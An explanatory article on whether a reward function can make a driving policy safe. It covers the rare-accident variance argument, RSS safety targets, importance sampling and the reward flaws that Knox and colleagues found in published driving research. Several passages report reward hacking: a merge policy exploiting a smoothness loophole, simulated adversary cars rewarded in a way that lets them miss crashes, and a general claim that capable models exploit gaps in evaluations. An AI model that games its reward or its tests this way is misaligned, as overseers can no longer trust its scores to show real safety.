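# Can a reward function specify safe driving? The case against it and the proposed alternatives

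## How a driving policy is trained and what safety demands of it

An automated car repeatedly senses its surroundings, plans what to do, and carries out the plan by steering, accelerating and braking. The driving policy is the planning part, a function that maps what the car observes to what it does next. Engineers can train this policy with reinforcement learning. They write a reward function, which assigns a number to every drive, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible.

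Researchers disagree about whether a reward function can specify safe driving. The leading critics, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua of the Israeli company Mobileye, argue that rewarding good driving on average cannot ensure safety, and that safety rules belong outside the learned part of the system. Others argue that a simple reward and enough simulated practice are sufficient.

### Trajectories, rewards and returns

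Merging into another lane is a small task, but it involves most of the difficulty of driving. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) studies a hard version, the double merge, in which cars approach from the left and the right and some on each side have to cross over before the roads split again. The car starts preparing 300 metres before a merge area that is 100 metres long. It travels at about 60 kilometres per hour and makes ten decisions a second, so one attempt takes roughly 250 decisions. For each decision, the policy receives a description of the scene (the lanes, and the position, speed and heading of every car within 100 metres) and returns an action. The full sequence of situations and actions is called a trajectory.

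The reward function turns a trajectory into a number. It can score each step and add up the scores, often with later steps counting for less, or it can score the trajectory as a whole. In the double merge, the reward had to cover whether the merge succeeded, how smoothly the car moved and the comfort of people in the other vehicles. The same paper considers a large negative reward, −*r*, for an accident. Expected return is the average total reward over all the trajectories a policy produces, each weighted by how often it occurs. The invented figures below show the calculation for two policies.

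| Outcome of the merge | Reward | Bold policy | Cautious policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth merge | 1 | 80% | 70% |
| Merge with hard braking | 0.4 | 15% | 10% |
| Missed merge | −1 | 4.9% | 20% |
| Collision | −100 | 0.1% | 0% |
| **Expected return** | | **0.71** | **0.54** |

Training on this reward would favour the bold policy, which crashes once in a thousand merges. A penalty of −300 would reverse the ranking, but very large penalties for very rare events cause statistical problems.

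### Learning by trial and learning by copying

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trying things out. The policy is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters, written θ, and it gives each possible action *a* in a situation *s* a probability π_θ(*a*|*s*). Because the choice is partly random, repeated attempts at the same merge come out differently. The method that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used, policy gradient, estimates from a batch of such attempts the direction in which to move θ so that expected return rises fastest:

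$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[\, R \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

Here *R* is the total reward of a trajectory and *T* the number of decisions in it. The sum on the right is the change in θ that would make the actions just taken more probable. Multiplying it by *R* makes those actions more likely if *R* is positive and less likely if it is negative. All 250 decisions are weighted by the same *R*, even the bad ones, so only averaging over many attempts separates the actions that helped from those that merely occurred in the same attempt. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the formula does not need the usual assumption that the next situation depends only on the present one and the car's own action. This matters on a road because what happens next also depends on other drivers, whose behaviour may depend on earlier events.

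Imitation learning trains a network without a reward function, which saves engineers from writing one and produces a passable driver quickly. Recorded human driving is split into pairs of a situation and the action the driver took, and the network is trained to match that action as closely as possible. But people act differently in the same situation, so the match is never exact, and small errors can take the car into situations missing from the recordings, where its errors grow. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) recommends using imitation to get a policy started and reinforcement learning to refine it. The double-merge experiment followed that order ten years earlier.

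Most of the trial and error takes place in simulation, because a policy that learns about collisions from its own experience has to crash. Xu and colleagues add that a usable policy often needs millions of interactions, which would be slow and expensive on real roads even if nobody got hurt. For the double merge, Mobileye's researchers divided the simulated cars into two groups, let one group learn while the other drove with a fixed policy, and swapped the roles over ten rounds. They offered the result only as a demonstration, because the simulator, the trajectory planner and the human driving data were proprietary.

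A simulator, however, is only a model of traffic, and a policy that drives well in it may do worse on real roads. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) argues that this gap is hard to close. Suppose engineers have shown that a simulator predicts the real accident rate of one policy almost perfectly. They then switch to a new policy which, with a probability of one in a hundred million, does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may not model that confusion, and its accuracy with the old policy is no evidence of its accuracy with the new one. The argument was made about testing finished systems, but it also applies to training, which replaces one policy with another thousands of times.

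### The true objective and the proxy

A learning algorithm improves whatever number it is given. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) calls what people want the "true objective" and the measurable stand-in used for training the "proxy". It defines the alignment problem as the gap between the two. There is no gap when the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and a sound proof checker decides the score, because a high score then means the proof is valid. Driving is far from this case, because nobody knows how to write its true objective, to "drive safely and comfortably", in full as a formula.

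One problem is that the objective contains a trade-off that society has never spelled out. In its account of its safety methodology, Mobileye gives the example of a residential street with parked cars on both sides. A child on an electric bike might ride out at any moment, and the safest car would drive slowly enough to stop in time even then. No human driver goes that slowly, because it would block the street, and people accept some "reasonable risk" in order to get anywhere. A reward function has to put numbers on this trade-off, as the invented scores for the merge did when they counted one collision as equal to a hundred missed merges. Xu and colleagues make the general point that safety, comfort, efficiency and compliance with the law are different things, and that combining them into one score biases what the policy learns.

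Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy while failing the true objective. If the merge reward measured smoothness only for the car itself, a policy could get full reward by moving smoothly into a gap too small for it and forcing the cars behind to brake hard. The double-merge reward included the comfort of other vehicles, which closes that loophole. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use the term slightly more narrowly, for exploiting weaknesses in an evaluation, and distinguish it from ordinary failure on cases the evaluation left out. Their example is a program that passes every supplied test but has a bug on an untested input. Either exploitation or ordinary failure can produce such a program, and neither requires intent to deceive. They expect the problem to grow with ability, since a more capable model can exploit subtler gaps.

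### Safety as a number

There is at least a numerical target for road deaths. The 2017 paper that introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's mathematical rules for safe distances, puts the probability of a fatal accident in one hour of human driving at about one in a million. It assumes that society will not accept machines that are only as good as people, and proposes a rate a thousand times lower, one fatality per billion hours. The proposal was inspired by the standards for air bags and aircraft, and the paper gives the same one-in-a-billion probability for a wing spontaneously coming off in mid-air.

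Both figures are round numbers. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) gives 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. At the average speed of 30 miles per hour that the RSS paper assumes, this is one death in about three million hours. The proposed target is therefore about 330 times lower than the 2025 American death rate, not a thousand times lower. It is still extremely demanding, and it is based on a judgement about what the public will tolerate, not on a measurement.

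The target matters to the argument because checking it would take so much driving. At 30 miles per hour, a billion hours is 30 billion miles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that a system that has an accident once in *N* hours on average will get through a test of *N* hours without one at least 13 percent of the time (close to 37 percent when accidents are very rare), so even a clean record of that length does not distinguish it from a system that never crashes. They add that any change to the planning software restarts the count. This step is the most contestable, since it treats experience with one version of the software as worthless for judging the next.

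A fatality rate also combines failures with different causes. In the car industry, functional safety concerns breakdowns, such as a chip that fails or a bug that stops the software from working as designed. An established standard, ISO 26262, covers it, with target failure rates for hardware and prescribed procedures for developing software. Nominal safety concerns the decisions of a system in which everything works. A car with flawless electronics can still pull out in front of a lorry if its policy selects that action. The RSS paper said in 2017 that no standard for nominal safety existed. The engineering body IEEE has since taken up the matter in a project called P2846, on safety in automated decision making. The dispute over reward functions is about nominal safety, though the 2016 paper, from the same team as the RSS paper, calls it "functional safety".

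Mobileye further divides the problem into perception and driving policy. Perception errors are easy to identify, since two people will agree on whether there was a car in front. Mobileye measures perception by the mean time between failures, which it tries to make as long as possible. For the driving policy, where people may disagree about whether yielding was the right choice, its goal is zero accidents caused by the policy. It could not keep a promise of no accidents at all, because a car boxed in on a motorway has no manoeuvre that would stop other cars from running into it. A promise to cause no accidents depends on a definition of blame that regulators would have to accept.

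### The critics and the opposing view

Mobileye sells driver-assistance and automated-driving systems, and its technology is in more than 250 million vehicles. Shashua founded the company in 1999 and is its chief executive. In July, Mobileye (2026) announced that he would step down once the board found a successor. The board had not named one by the end of October, according to Globes' *Mobileye falls despite beating analysts on Q3* (2026). Shalev-Shwartz is chief technology officer and a professor of computer science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Mobileye's company profile, *Prof. Shai Shalev-Shwartz*, credits him with co-developing RSS and leading work on the safety framework underlying all its systems.

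The critics therefore have a commercial interest in their conclusion. Mobileye describes RSS as the basis of the driving policy in its automated cars and reports that its vice president for standards chairs the IEEE project. If a regulator accepted the case against reward functions, Mobileye would already be selling the remedy. The interest also extends beyond cars, because the 2026 paper is about AI systems in general, and in 2024 its two authors founded another company, doubleAI, whose stated mission, according to Mobileye, is "to crack the code of superintelligence". These interests are a reason to examine the assumptions behind the mathematics closely, such as the target of one in a billion and the definition of an accident that a car has caused. They don't affect the mathematics itself, which anyone can check.

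Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua oppose training a driving policy by specifying an outcome, rewarding the model for reaching it, and letting it learn how to get there. They grant that recent successes in mathematical reasoning make this approach attractive. For driving, it would mean a short reward function for arriving without a collision and an enormous amount of simulated practice. The best evidence for it comes from policies trained by self-play, in traffic made up of other learning drivers.

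Mobileye also trains by self-play. At the CES trade fair in 2025, it presented Artificial Community Intelligence, a method in which simulated cars, pedestrians and buses share a mapped road network and driving behaviour emerges from their encounters. Techtime's *Mobileye Develops a "Social Intelligence" Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* describes it as reinforcement learning with many agents, run for billions of simulated hours. Mobileye's design keeps a separate safety layer beside the learned decisions. The disagreement is over whether a car needs that layer or whether a policy can learn safety from the reward.

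## Why rare accidents are hard to control through an average reward

In the invented merge example, the bold policy scored higher than the cautious one when the penalty for a collision was 100 and lower when it was 300. The two policies tied at a penalty of 271, because the bold policy earned 0.271 more per merge, excluding collisions, and collided once in a thousand merges. A designer can find this threshold when collisions are common enough to count. In their 2016 paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the method fails at the accident rates a real car has to reach.

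### The size of the penalty

Their example is overtaking. A trajectory that contains an accident gets the reward −*r*. Every other trajectory gets something between −1 and 1, depending on whether the car got past and how smoothly it moved. If a policy has an accident with probability *p*, and its accident-free trajectories earn *m* on average, its expected return is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = (1-p)\,m - p\,r$$

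An accident with probability *p* and penalty *r* affects the average reward only through the product *pr*. If that product is tiny, a policy gains more from a few extra overtakes than it loses from crashing, and training may settle on reckless driving. To keep the probability of an accident below *p*, the designer has to make *pr* large compared with the ordinary rewards, which means *r* ≫ 1/*p*.

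The condition is slightly stronger than it needs to be. Ordinary rewards differ by at most 2, so a penalty above 2/*p* gives any policy with accident probability *p* a lower average reward than one that never crashes. The condition does give the right order of magnitude. In the 2016 paper's example, *p* is 10⁻⁹, so the penalty must exceed a billion. That *p* is the probability per manoeuvre, whereas Mobileye's later target of one in a billion is per hour. An hour could contain 144 merges of 25 seconds each, so the hourly target would require an even smaller *p* and a larger penalty.

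### The noise in the average

Training never sees the expected return. It sees an average over a batch of trajectories, and the reliability of that average depends on the variance of the return. Lemma 3 of the 2016 paper gives a lower bound on the variance, and the proof takes two steps. Variance is the mean of the squared return minus the square of the mean return. Accidents alone contribute *pr*² to the mean of the squares, and the mean return can be no further from zero than *pr* + (1 − *p*). Therefore

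$$\mathrm{Var}[R] \;\ge\; p r^2 - \bigl(pr + (1-p)\bigr)^2 \;\approx\; p r^2 \qquad \text{for } r \ge 1/p$$

Averaging over *n* trajectories divides the variance by *n*, so getting an average accurate to about 1 takes a number of trajectories roughly equal to the single-trajectory variance. The figures below are for *p* = 10⁻⁹.

| Penalty *r* | Effect on expected return, *pr* | Variance due to accidents, *pr*² | Trajectories for an average accurate to about 1 |
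|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | a handful |
| 10⁹ | 1 | 10⁹ | 10⁹ |
| 10¹⁰ | 10 | 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ |

With an accident penalty of 100, the average reward is easy to estimate, but accidents barely affect it. A penalty of 10¹⁰ makes accidents matter, but estimating one policy's average reward to an accuracy of 1 then takes a hundred billion merges. At 25 seconds each, they come to about 79,000 years of driving, and training changes the policy thousands of times.

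No choice of *r* avoids this problem. In *n* trajectories there will be about *np* accidents, give or take the square root of *np*, so estimating the accident rate to within 10 percent takes about a hundred accidents, or 100/*p* trajectories, whatever the penalty. A small penalty makes the accident rate irrelevant to the score, but it doesn't make the rate any easier to estimate.

This makes training erratic. Almost every batch contains no accident, so the update reinforces whatever completes more overtakes, including driving too close. When, very rarely, a batch does contain an accident, all the decisions in that trajectory get a weight of −10¹⁰, including the sensible ones, and this one update outweighs everything the policy has learned. The 2016 paper adds a simpler bound. Any algorithm that learns about accidents by having them needs at least about 1/*p* trajectories, because a policy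 drives that many on average before its first accident.

A standard remedy for noisy gradients is to subtract a baseline *b*, an estimate of the expected return, and weight each decision by *R* − *b*. This leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as *b* does not depend on the action being judged or on anything that happens later. It works well when returns share a large common component. If every merge earned between 99 and 101, subtracting 100 would remove most of the noise. In the last row of the table, however, the expected return is about −10, and subtracting it moves an ordinary merge to about +10 and leaves an accident at about −10¹⁰. A baseline that varied with the situation could do better, but the algorithm would have to estimate it from the same trajectories. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that the estimate of the baseline would then have the high variance instead.

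Lemma 3 concerns the return, and the paper infers from it that the gradient must be even harder to estimate. Liu and Feng (2024) prove a separate theorem about the gradient in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. They divide the data into rare critical events and ordinary ones, and assume that the ordinary ones contribute nothing to the gradient on average. They also assume that the squared size of a single gradient sample does not depend on whether the event was critical. If critical events make up one in a million, the usual estimate then has at least a million times the variance of an estimate that uses only the critical events. They consider the assumption about size plausible mainly at the start of training, when the network's parameters are random.

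In Liu and Feng's theorem, the noise comes from the large amount of uninformative driving, and discarding that driving removes it. The noise in Lemma 3 would remain even if the algorithm discarded everything except the handful of accidents, because it comes from the huge penalty on them.

### The same arithmetic in testing

The 2017 paper on RSS applies similar reasoning to finished cars. If a car has an independent probability *p* of an accident in each hour of driving, it completes *m* hours without one with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*. For *p* below 0.1, 1 − *p* is at least *e*^(−2*p*), so the car passes a test of 1/*p* hours without an accident with probability at least *e*⁻², or 13.5 percent. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that no fixed test procedure with only 1/*p* hours of driving can reliably tell this car from one that never crashes.

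By this estimate, checking that a car is as safe as human drivers takes 30 million miles, and checking that it meets Mobileye's target takes 30 billion. Even then, an accident-free record provides only some evidence that the car meets the target. Ruling out an accident rate of *p* per hour with 95 percent confidence takes about 3/*p* hours of driving without an accident, or 90 billion miles for Mobileye's target.

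The calculation applies to deaths, but crashes in general are much more common. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) puts the crash rate of average American drivers at 1.9 per million miles, which is about 170 times the rate of road deaths. A fleet therefore gathers evidence about crashes far sooner than about deaths. But estimating the death rate from the crash rate requires assuming that an automated car's crashes are as likely to kill as a human driver's. Where the miles are driven also matters, because a company could, as the 2017 paper warns, collect them on empty roads where nothing tests the driving policy.

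### What the argument leaves open

An adequate reward function could still exist despite these problems. With a penalty of 10¹⁰ per accident, the expected return ranks policies correctly on accidents. A policy that crashes once in a billion merges loses 10 points per merge on average compared with one that never crashes, which is more than it could recover by merging well. But averaging sampled returns fails to reveal this ranking. The 2016 paper nevertheless concludes that the solution must be a new architecture, with hard constraints outside the learned part, and not "numerical conditioning tricks".

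That conclusion also assumes that the policy encounters hazards only as often as its own driving produces them, that an accident-free trajectory contains no information about how close the car came to an accident, and that learning to avoid one kind of crash does not help with other kinds. Engineers can change the first two conditions, but whether the third holds is an empirical question about learning.

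The argument is also weak early in training, when a policy that crashes in one merge out of ten provides plenty of crashes to learn from. It gets stronger as the policy improves because, as Liu and Feng note, better driving makes critical events rarer, which makes further improvement harder. How far habits learned from common crashes also prevent rare ones is an empirical question, and the best evidence comes from the policies trained by self-play.

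### Practising on hazards

The most direct response to the rarity of accidents is to add hazards to the simulator. Engineers can replay dangerous scenes more often, raise the difficulty gradually, or train other simulated cars to attack. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) points out that these methods differ mainly in the distribution of scenes they train on, while the form of the learning stays the same.

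Training on dangerous situations usually helps, though by very different amounts. In *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), a policy trained on replayed traffic crashed in 18.7 percent of tests, and one trained against adversarial traffic in 16.0 percent. Selecting the attacks by how much the policy could learn from them lowered the rate to 11.8 percent. With this selection, the rate fell below 16 percent after 564,000 training steps, compared with 950,000 for plain adversarial training. In *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy also learned more from hazards aimed at its current weaknesses than from random ones.

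Other results are less encouraging. *CriticalScenes* (2026) trained two existing planners on generated hazards and tested them in a different simulated environment. SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 52.7 to 28.2 percent, but UniAD's fell only from 66.7 to 65.2 percent, even though its driving matched recorded driving much more closely than before. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) used a yes-or-no collision signal to study a hazard that an obstacle hides from the car until late. Failures persisted after long training, and the paper concludes that repeated exposure was not enough. Its method adds demonstrations and corrections from a human driver.

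These experiments show that exposing a policy to more hazards can make it safer, but the accident rates are still higher than those the 2016 argument concerns. A policy that crashes in 11.8 percent of tests produces an accident every eight or nine trajectories, even if the tests are much harder than ordinary traffic. The approach also assumes that the generated hazards include the ones that matter.

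Oversampling also changes the objective. If a child runs out from between parked cars in every tenth training scene, the policy with the highest average reward crawls down every residential street. To learn from frequent hazards without this distortion, the algorithm has to correct for their inflated frequency.

### Importance sampling and rare-event simulation

Importance sampling makes the correction with weights. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of a trajectory *x* in natural traffic and *q*(*x*) its probability in a simulator that exaggerates hazards. Then

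$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[R(x)] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[R(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

If the simulator produces a hazard a thousand times too often, each occurrence is given a weight of one thousandth. The estimate is unbiased if *q* gives nonzero probability to every trajectory that is possible under *P* and affects the result.

This can greatly reduce the number of trajectories needed. In the last row of the table, the accident probability is 10⁻⁹ and the penalty is 10¹⁰. If the altered simulator produces accidents in one trajectory out of a hundred, each with a weight of 10⁻⁷, then a weighted accident carries a penalty of 1,000 and happens with probability 0.01. The average effect is still 10, but the variance drops from 10¹¹ to about 10⁴, so ten thousand trajectories give as precise an estimate as a hundred billion from the original simulator.

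The example assumes that the simulator makes every kind of accident more frequent by the same factor. Suppose it leaves one kind, which accounts for a tenth of all accidents, at its natural rate. That kind alone contributes a variance of 10¹⁰. Worse, ten thousand trajectories would almost certainly contain no example of it, so the engineers would get a steady estimate of 9 instead of 10, with no sign of the error. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes the general difficulty that the estimates are right on average, but with few simulations it is hard to know how far to trust them.

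Researchers were using these weights in reinforcement learning before the dispute began. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, learned the value of a fixed policy in a simulator whose rate of rare events they could adjust, and proved that the estimates converge. Their method requires the true rate of the event, and the event must not depend on what the learner does. It suits a gust of wind or a broken network link better than traffic, because a car that leaves small gaps makes other drivers brake and swerve around it. Ciosek and Whiteson (2017), in *OFFER*, improved the policy and the choice of rare conditions together, for conditions that a simulator can control.

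Feng and colleagues applied the method at scale to road-traffic testing. They trained the surrounding cars to drive naturally most of the time and to make a hostile move at selected moments. They removed from the training data the moments when no action affected the risk of a crash. In one experiment this discarded 99.3 percent of the time steps, and learning succeeded, while training on all the data made no progress. On a simulated two-lane highway, estimating the crash rate to within 30 percent took 91,000 tests, compared with 190 million in natural traffic. They also drove a real Lincoln among virtual cars on two test tracks and reached the same precision after 156 and 117 tests, though with simplified models of the other drivers.

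Their work also shows how a reward can mislead. The hostile cars were rewarded for making the estimate less noisy, so a crash earned a negative reward and a test without one earned zero. A policy could improve its score by missing crashes. When the hostile cars learned from data from their own current policy, the test underestimated the crash rate. The researchers avoided this by collecting the data with a separate, fixed policy that made a hostile move one percent of the time.

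*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies rare-event search to commercial software, the planner of an automated truck. The tests added errors to the planner's estimate of a nearby vehicle's position. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 episodes. A reinforcement learning search caused collisions in 94.6 percent of 300 episodes, but it tended to repeat one pattern of failure, with very improbable errors. A generative model caused only nine collisions in 300 episodes, but they were more varied and more probable. In four of them, the truck could not have braked in time. The other five were failures of the planner.

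Finding a failure is easier than measuring how often it happens. Warner and colleagues set the size of the position errors from an assumed safety requirement, not from measurements of a real sensor. Another method, subset simulation, estimates how often a rare failure happens by splitting it into stages. If one drive in ten gets dangerously close to another car, and one in ten of those gets closer still, nine such stages reach a frequency of one in a billion drives, and each stage needs only a modest number of simulations. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing in industry, reports that practitioners already use subset simulation and see the large number of variables in a traffic scene as its main limit.

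All these methods need a model of natural traffic, and the weights are only as good as that model. *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt the model in the cases that matter most, which is that simulators usually vary physical conditions independently. If a slippery road, late braking and poor visibility each have a probability of one in a thousand, the probability of all three together under independence is one in a billion. Heavy rain can cause all three at once, so the true probability may be thousands of times higher.

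Mobileye's position on simulators is less settled than the objections in the 2017 paper suggest. *Misc stuff*, a blog post by Foretellix, which sells testing tools, reports a talk in which Shashua was asked how to validate the double-merge policy. He answered that only simulation could do it, with a model of how people drive that includes reckless drivers.

### Near misses and learned estimates of risk

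Designers can also penalise near misses, which gives the policy information before an accident happens. The penalty could apply, for instance, whenever the time to collision (the time until two vehicles would meet if neither changed course or speed) falls below a threshold. If near misses happen once in 100,000 merges, a penalty of a million on each gives the same average penalty per merge, 10, as the penalty of 10¹⁰ on accidents, but the variance is 10⁷ instead of 10¹¹.

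This works only if fewer near misses mean fewer accidents. Li and colleagues favour learning from near misses and argue that crash records alone are too sparse, but they also say the connection is uncertain. Very short times to collision signal danger, but there is no agreed threshold for values between about 1 and 2.5 seconds, and a great many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely. Li and colleagues consider such measures reliable for ranking encounters by severity but not for calculating absolute risk. The 2017 paper makes a similar objection to counting how often a safety driver has to take over: the relation between "almost an accident" and an accident probably doesn't hold in the rare, difficult cases. A policy could learn to keep generous gaps in ordinary traffic, and so have very few near misses, but still handle an unusual junction badly.

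Engineers can train a value function instead of fixing a threshold by hand. A value function is a network that estimates from the present situation how much reward will follow, or how likely a crash is. Temporal-difference learning trains it by comparing each estimate with the estimate one step later, which lets it combine information from different drives. If one drive shows that following closely sometimes leads to hard braking, and another shows that hard braking at that distance sometimes leads to a collision, the value function links close following to collisions even though neither drive contained the whole sequence. For systems with a finite number of states, *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* proves that temporal-difference learning can reach a given relative accuracy with far less data than direct averaging.

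Joining drives in this way is valid only if the description of the situation includes everything that affects what happens next. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that this holds in traffic, because another driver's next move may depend on earlier events. They show that a value function can still be defined on the whole history of a drive, but hardly any two drives have the same history, so much less can be joined. They also found the estimates complicated, so they used simple baselines in their own experiment.

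A value function also needs examples of danger to learn from. Its estimates start out random, and Feng and colleagues point out that when crashes are almost absent from the data, the function learns nothing by comparing one random estimate with the next. *ScenePilot* (2026) therefore trained its risk network over 400,000 simulated steps on traffic that a second policy had learned to make hazardous. Collisions were still too sparse to learn from alone, so it added a signal based on distance.

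## What published driving rewards ask for

In the overtaking example, holding accidents to one in a billion required a penalty of more than a billion. Penalties in published research are far smaller. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues examined rewards that researchers had used to train driving policies. Most of the rewards they could test scored a drive that ends in a crash higher than leaving the car parked.

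The researchers, from Bosch, the University of Texas at Austin and Sony AI, surveyed 19 papers. These included every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they found in the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and some from venues specialising in automated driving. They studied ten of the papers closely. Only one of the ten described its training problem completely, so they wrote to the other research teams for details such as the length of a time step and the events that ended a drive.

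They then applied the eight checks in the table. A reward that fails any of the top four has a fault, while failing any of the bottom four is a warning that the reward needs a closer look.

| Check | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving, not only for results. | 13 of 19 papers used shaping |
| Preference order | The reward ranks two drives in the opposite order to people. | 7 of 9 testable rewards |
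| Indifference point | Driving pays better than parking at a crash rate people would reject. | 9 of 9 |
| Learnable loophole | The policy keeps doing something undesirable because the reward pays for it. | One example, from a racing game |
| Missing attribute | The reward leaves out a result that matters, such as the passengers' experience. | No count |
| Redundant attribute | Two terms count the same harm, as a collision penalty and a repair bill would. | No count |
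| Trial-and-error design | The designers adjust the reward until the trained policy looks right. | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward or of the training problem. | 9 of 10 papers |

Knox and colleagues object to designing rewards by trial and error. They argue that the reward is supposed to define the problem, and that adjusting it until one algorithm does well fits the problem to the algorithm. The adjusted reward may then have unknown effects in situations the designers never tried. Knox and colleagues do accept changes that correct the designers' understanding of what they want.

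### Paying for habits instead of results

A reward for arriving safely comes only at the end of a drive. Reward shaping gives earlier feedback by rewarding behaviour that usually goes with good driving. The reward functions in the 13 papers reward keeping to the centre of the lane, overtaking, steering straight or leaving larger gaps, or penalise changing lanes. Each of these is wrong in some situations. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

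Shaping often speeds up learning, so a designer can easily miss that the policy that now earns the most reward may be worse than the best policy under the original reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a bonus for staying near the lane centre, which, combined with the usual safety terms, can leave a car permanently stuck behind a slow vehicle.

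Penalties for real costs, such as fuel, can also conflict with safety. A fuel penalty discourages hard acceleration, even when accelerating would avoid a collision. But fuel does cost money, and a correctly weighted penalty would hardly ever outweigh a crash. Being in the exact centre of a lane, by contrast, has no value in itself, so a policy that gives up safety for it gains nothing in return.

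Safe forms of shaping exist. In the best-known one, the designer assigns every situation *s* a potential Φ(*s*), and each step from *s* to *s*′ earns the bonus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Without discounting (γ = 1), the bonuses over a whole drive add up to the final potential minus the initial one. If all drives end at the same potential, the total does not depend on what the car did in between, and the ranking of policies stays as it was. A car that drifted out of its lane would lose points and get them back on returning. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely used shaping. None of the eight separated it from the true reward or offered a guarantee of this kind.

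### A crash halfway or a parked car

People find it hard to score drives on a consistent scale, but they can often say which of two is better. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking place. Anyone would prefer the parked car. Knox and colleagues could calculate both cars' returns under nine of the ten rewards, but not the tenth, because collisions appeared to be impossible in its task.

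| Task | Parked | Crash halfway | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd | −120 | −2,342 | −31 |
| Left turn at an intersection | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout | −50 | 602 | 1,225 |
| Town driving, original reward of the CARLA simulator | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| Town driving, with penalties for steering against the command | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 |
| Town driving, with a separate motion planner | −3,711 | 175 | 550 |
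| Town driving, with a preset target speed | 25 | 599 | 1,200 |
| Motorway driving | 0 | 674 | 1,358 |
| Racing game | 0 | 532,980 | 1,065,960 |

Only the crowd and left-turn rewards score the parked car higher. (The paper's appendix gives −516 for the crash in the crowd, but the reward's formula gives −2,342, and that value reproduces the published result.) The figures depend on assumptions about speed and route length, often one kilometre, but other reasonable assumptions would not close most of the gaps.

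The seven rewards fail mainly because they add points continuously for driving but deduct them only once for a crash. In the roundabout task, a car moving at five metres per second earned 5 points every tenth of a second and lost 10 for a collision, so a crash cancelled the points from a fifth of a second of driving. The original CARLA reward gave one point per metre and deducted at most 0.00002 points for collision damage.

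All nine rewards score arrival above a crash, because a crash ends the drive and forfeits any reward the rest of it would have earned. A policy that can avoid a collision and carry on therefore earns more by doing so. The fault matters when the policy cannot drive safely, such as in thick fog, and should stay where it is.

### How many crashes a reward tolerates

The crowd and left-turn rewards rank the parked car correctly, but they could still make reckless driving worthwhile. To find out, Knox and colleagues calculated an indifference point, the success rate at which driving and parking have the same expected return. If *G* is the return of a drive and *p* the probability of arriving, the indifference point solves

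$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrival}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Suppose arrival is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −90. If *p* is the probability of arrival, driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when 10*p* − 90(1 − *p*) = 0, which gives *p* = 0.9. At that rate the car completes nine drives for every crash. If the route is one kilometre long and the crash happens halfway, the car travels 9.5 kilometres per collision. Any policy that crashes less often than that has a higher expected reward for driving than for staying parked.

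With the parked car at zero, the penalty *C* that sets the indifference point at *D* kilometres per collision is

$$C = G_{\text{arrival}}\left(\frac{D}{L} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

where *L* is the length of the route in kilometres. For a million kilometres per collision, the penalty has to be 9,999,995, or about 10⁷. This is not an extravagant standard. At the crash rate that Feng and colleagues give, the average American driver has one crash every 850,000 kilometres or so.

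The crowd reward reached its indifference point at 1.02 kilometres per collision and the left-turn reward at 0.11. Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying the police-reported rate for that age group by 37. Even the crowd reward, the strictest of the nine, would make driving worthwhile for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers.

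One of the nine tasks was a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say real-world safety standards should not apply to it. The crowd and left-turn routes were only 40 and 20 metres long and were almost entirely difficult driving, whereas the teenager's average includes many easy kilometres. A fairer comparison would narrow the gap, but probably not by a factor of 2,000.

### The car that learns to stay parked

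Small penalties serve a practical purpose. Early in training a policy crashes constantly, and if the penalty is heavy, the algorithm may correctly learn that such a policy should not drive at all. The car then stays parked and never gets the practice it needs. In the example above, a policy that crashes in one attempt out of five has an expected return of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10, so parking is better. With a penalty of 10⁷, parking is better until the policy crashes less than about once in a million attempts.

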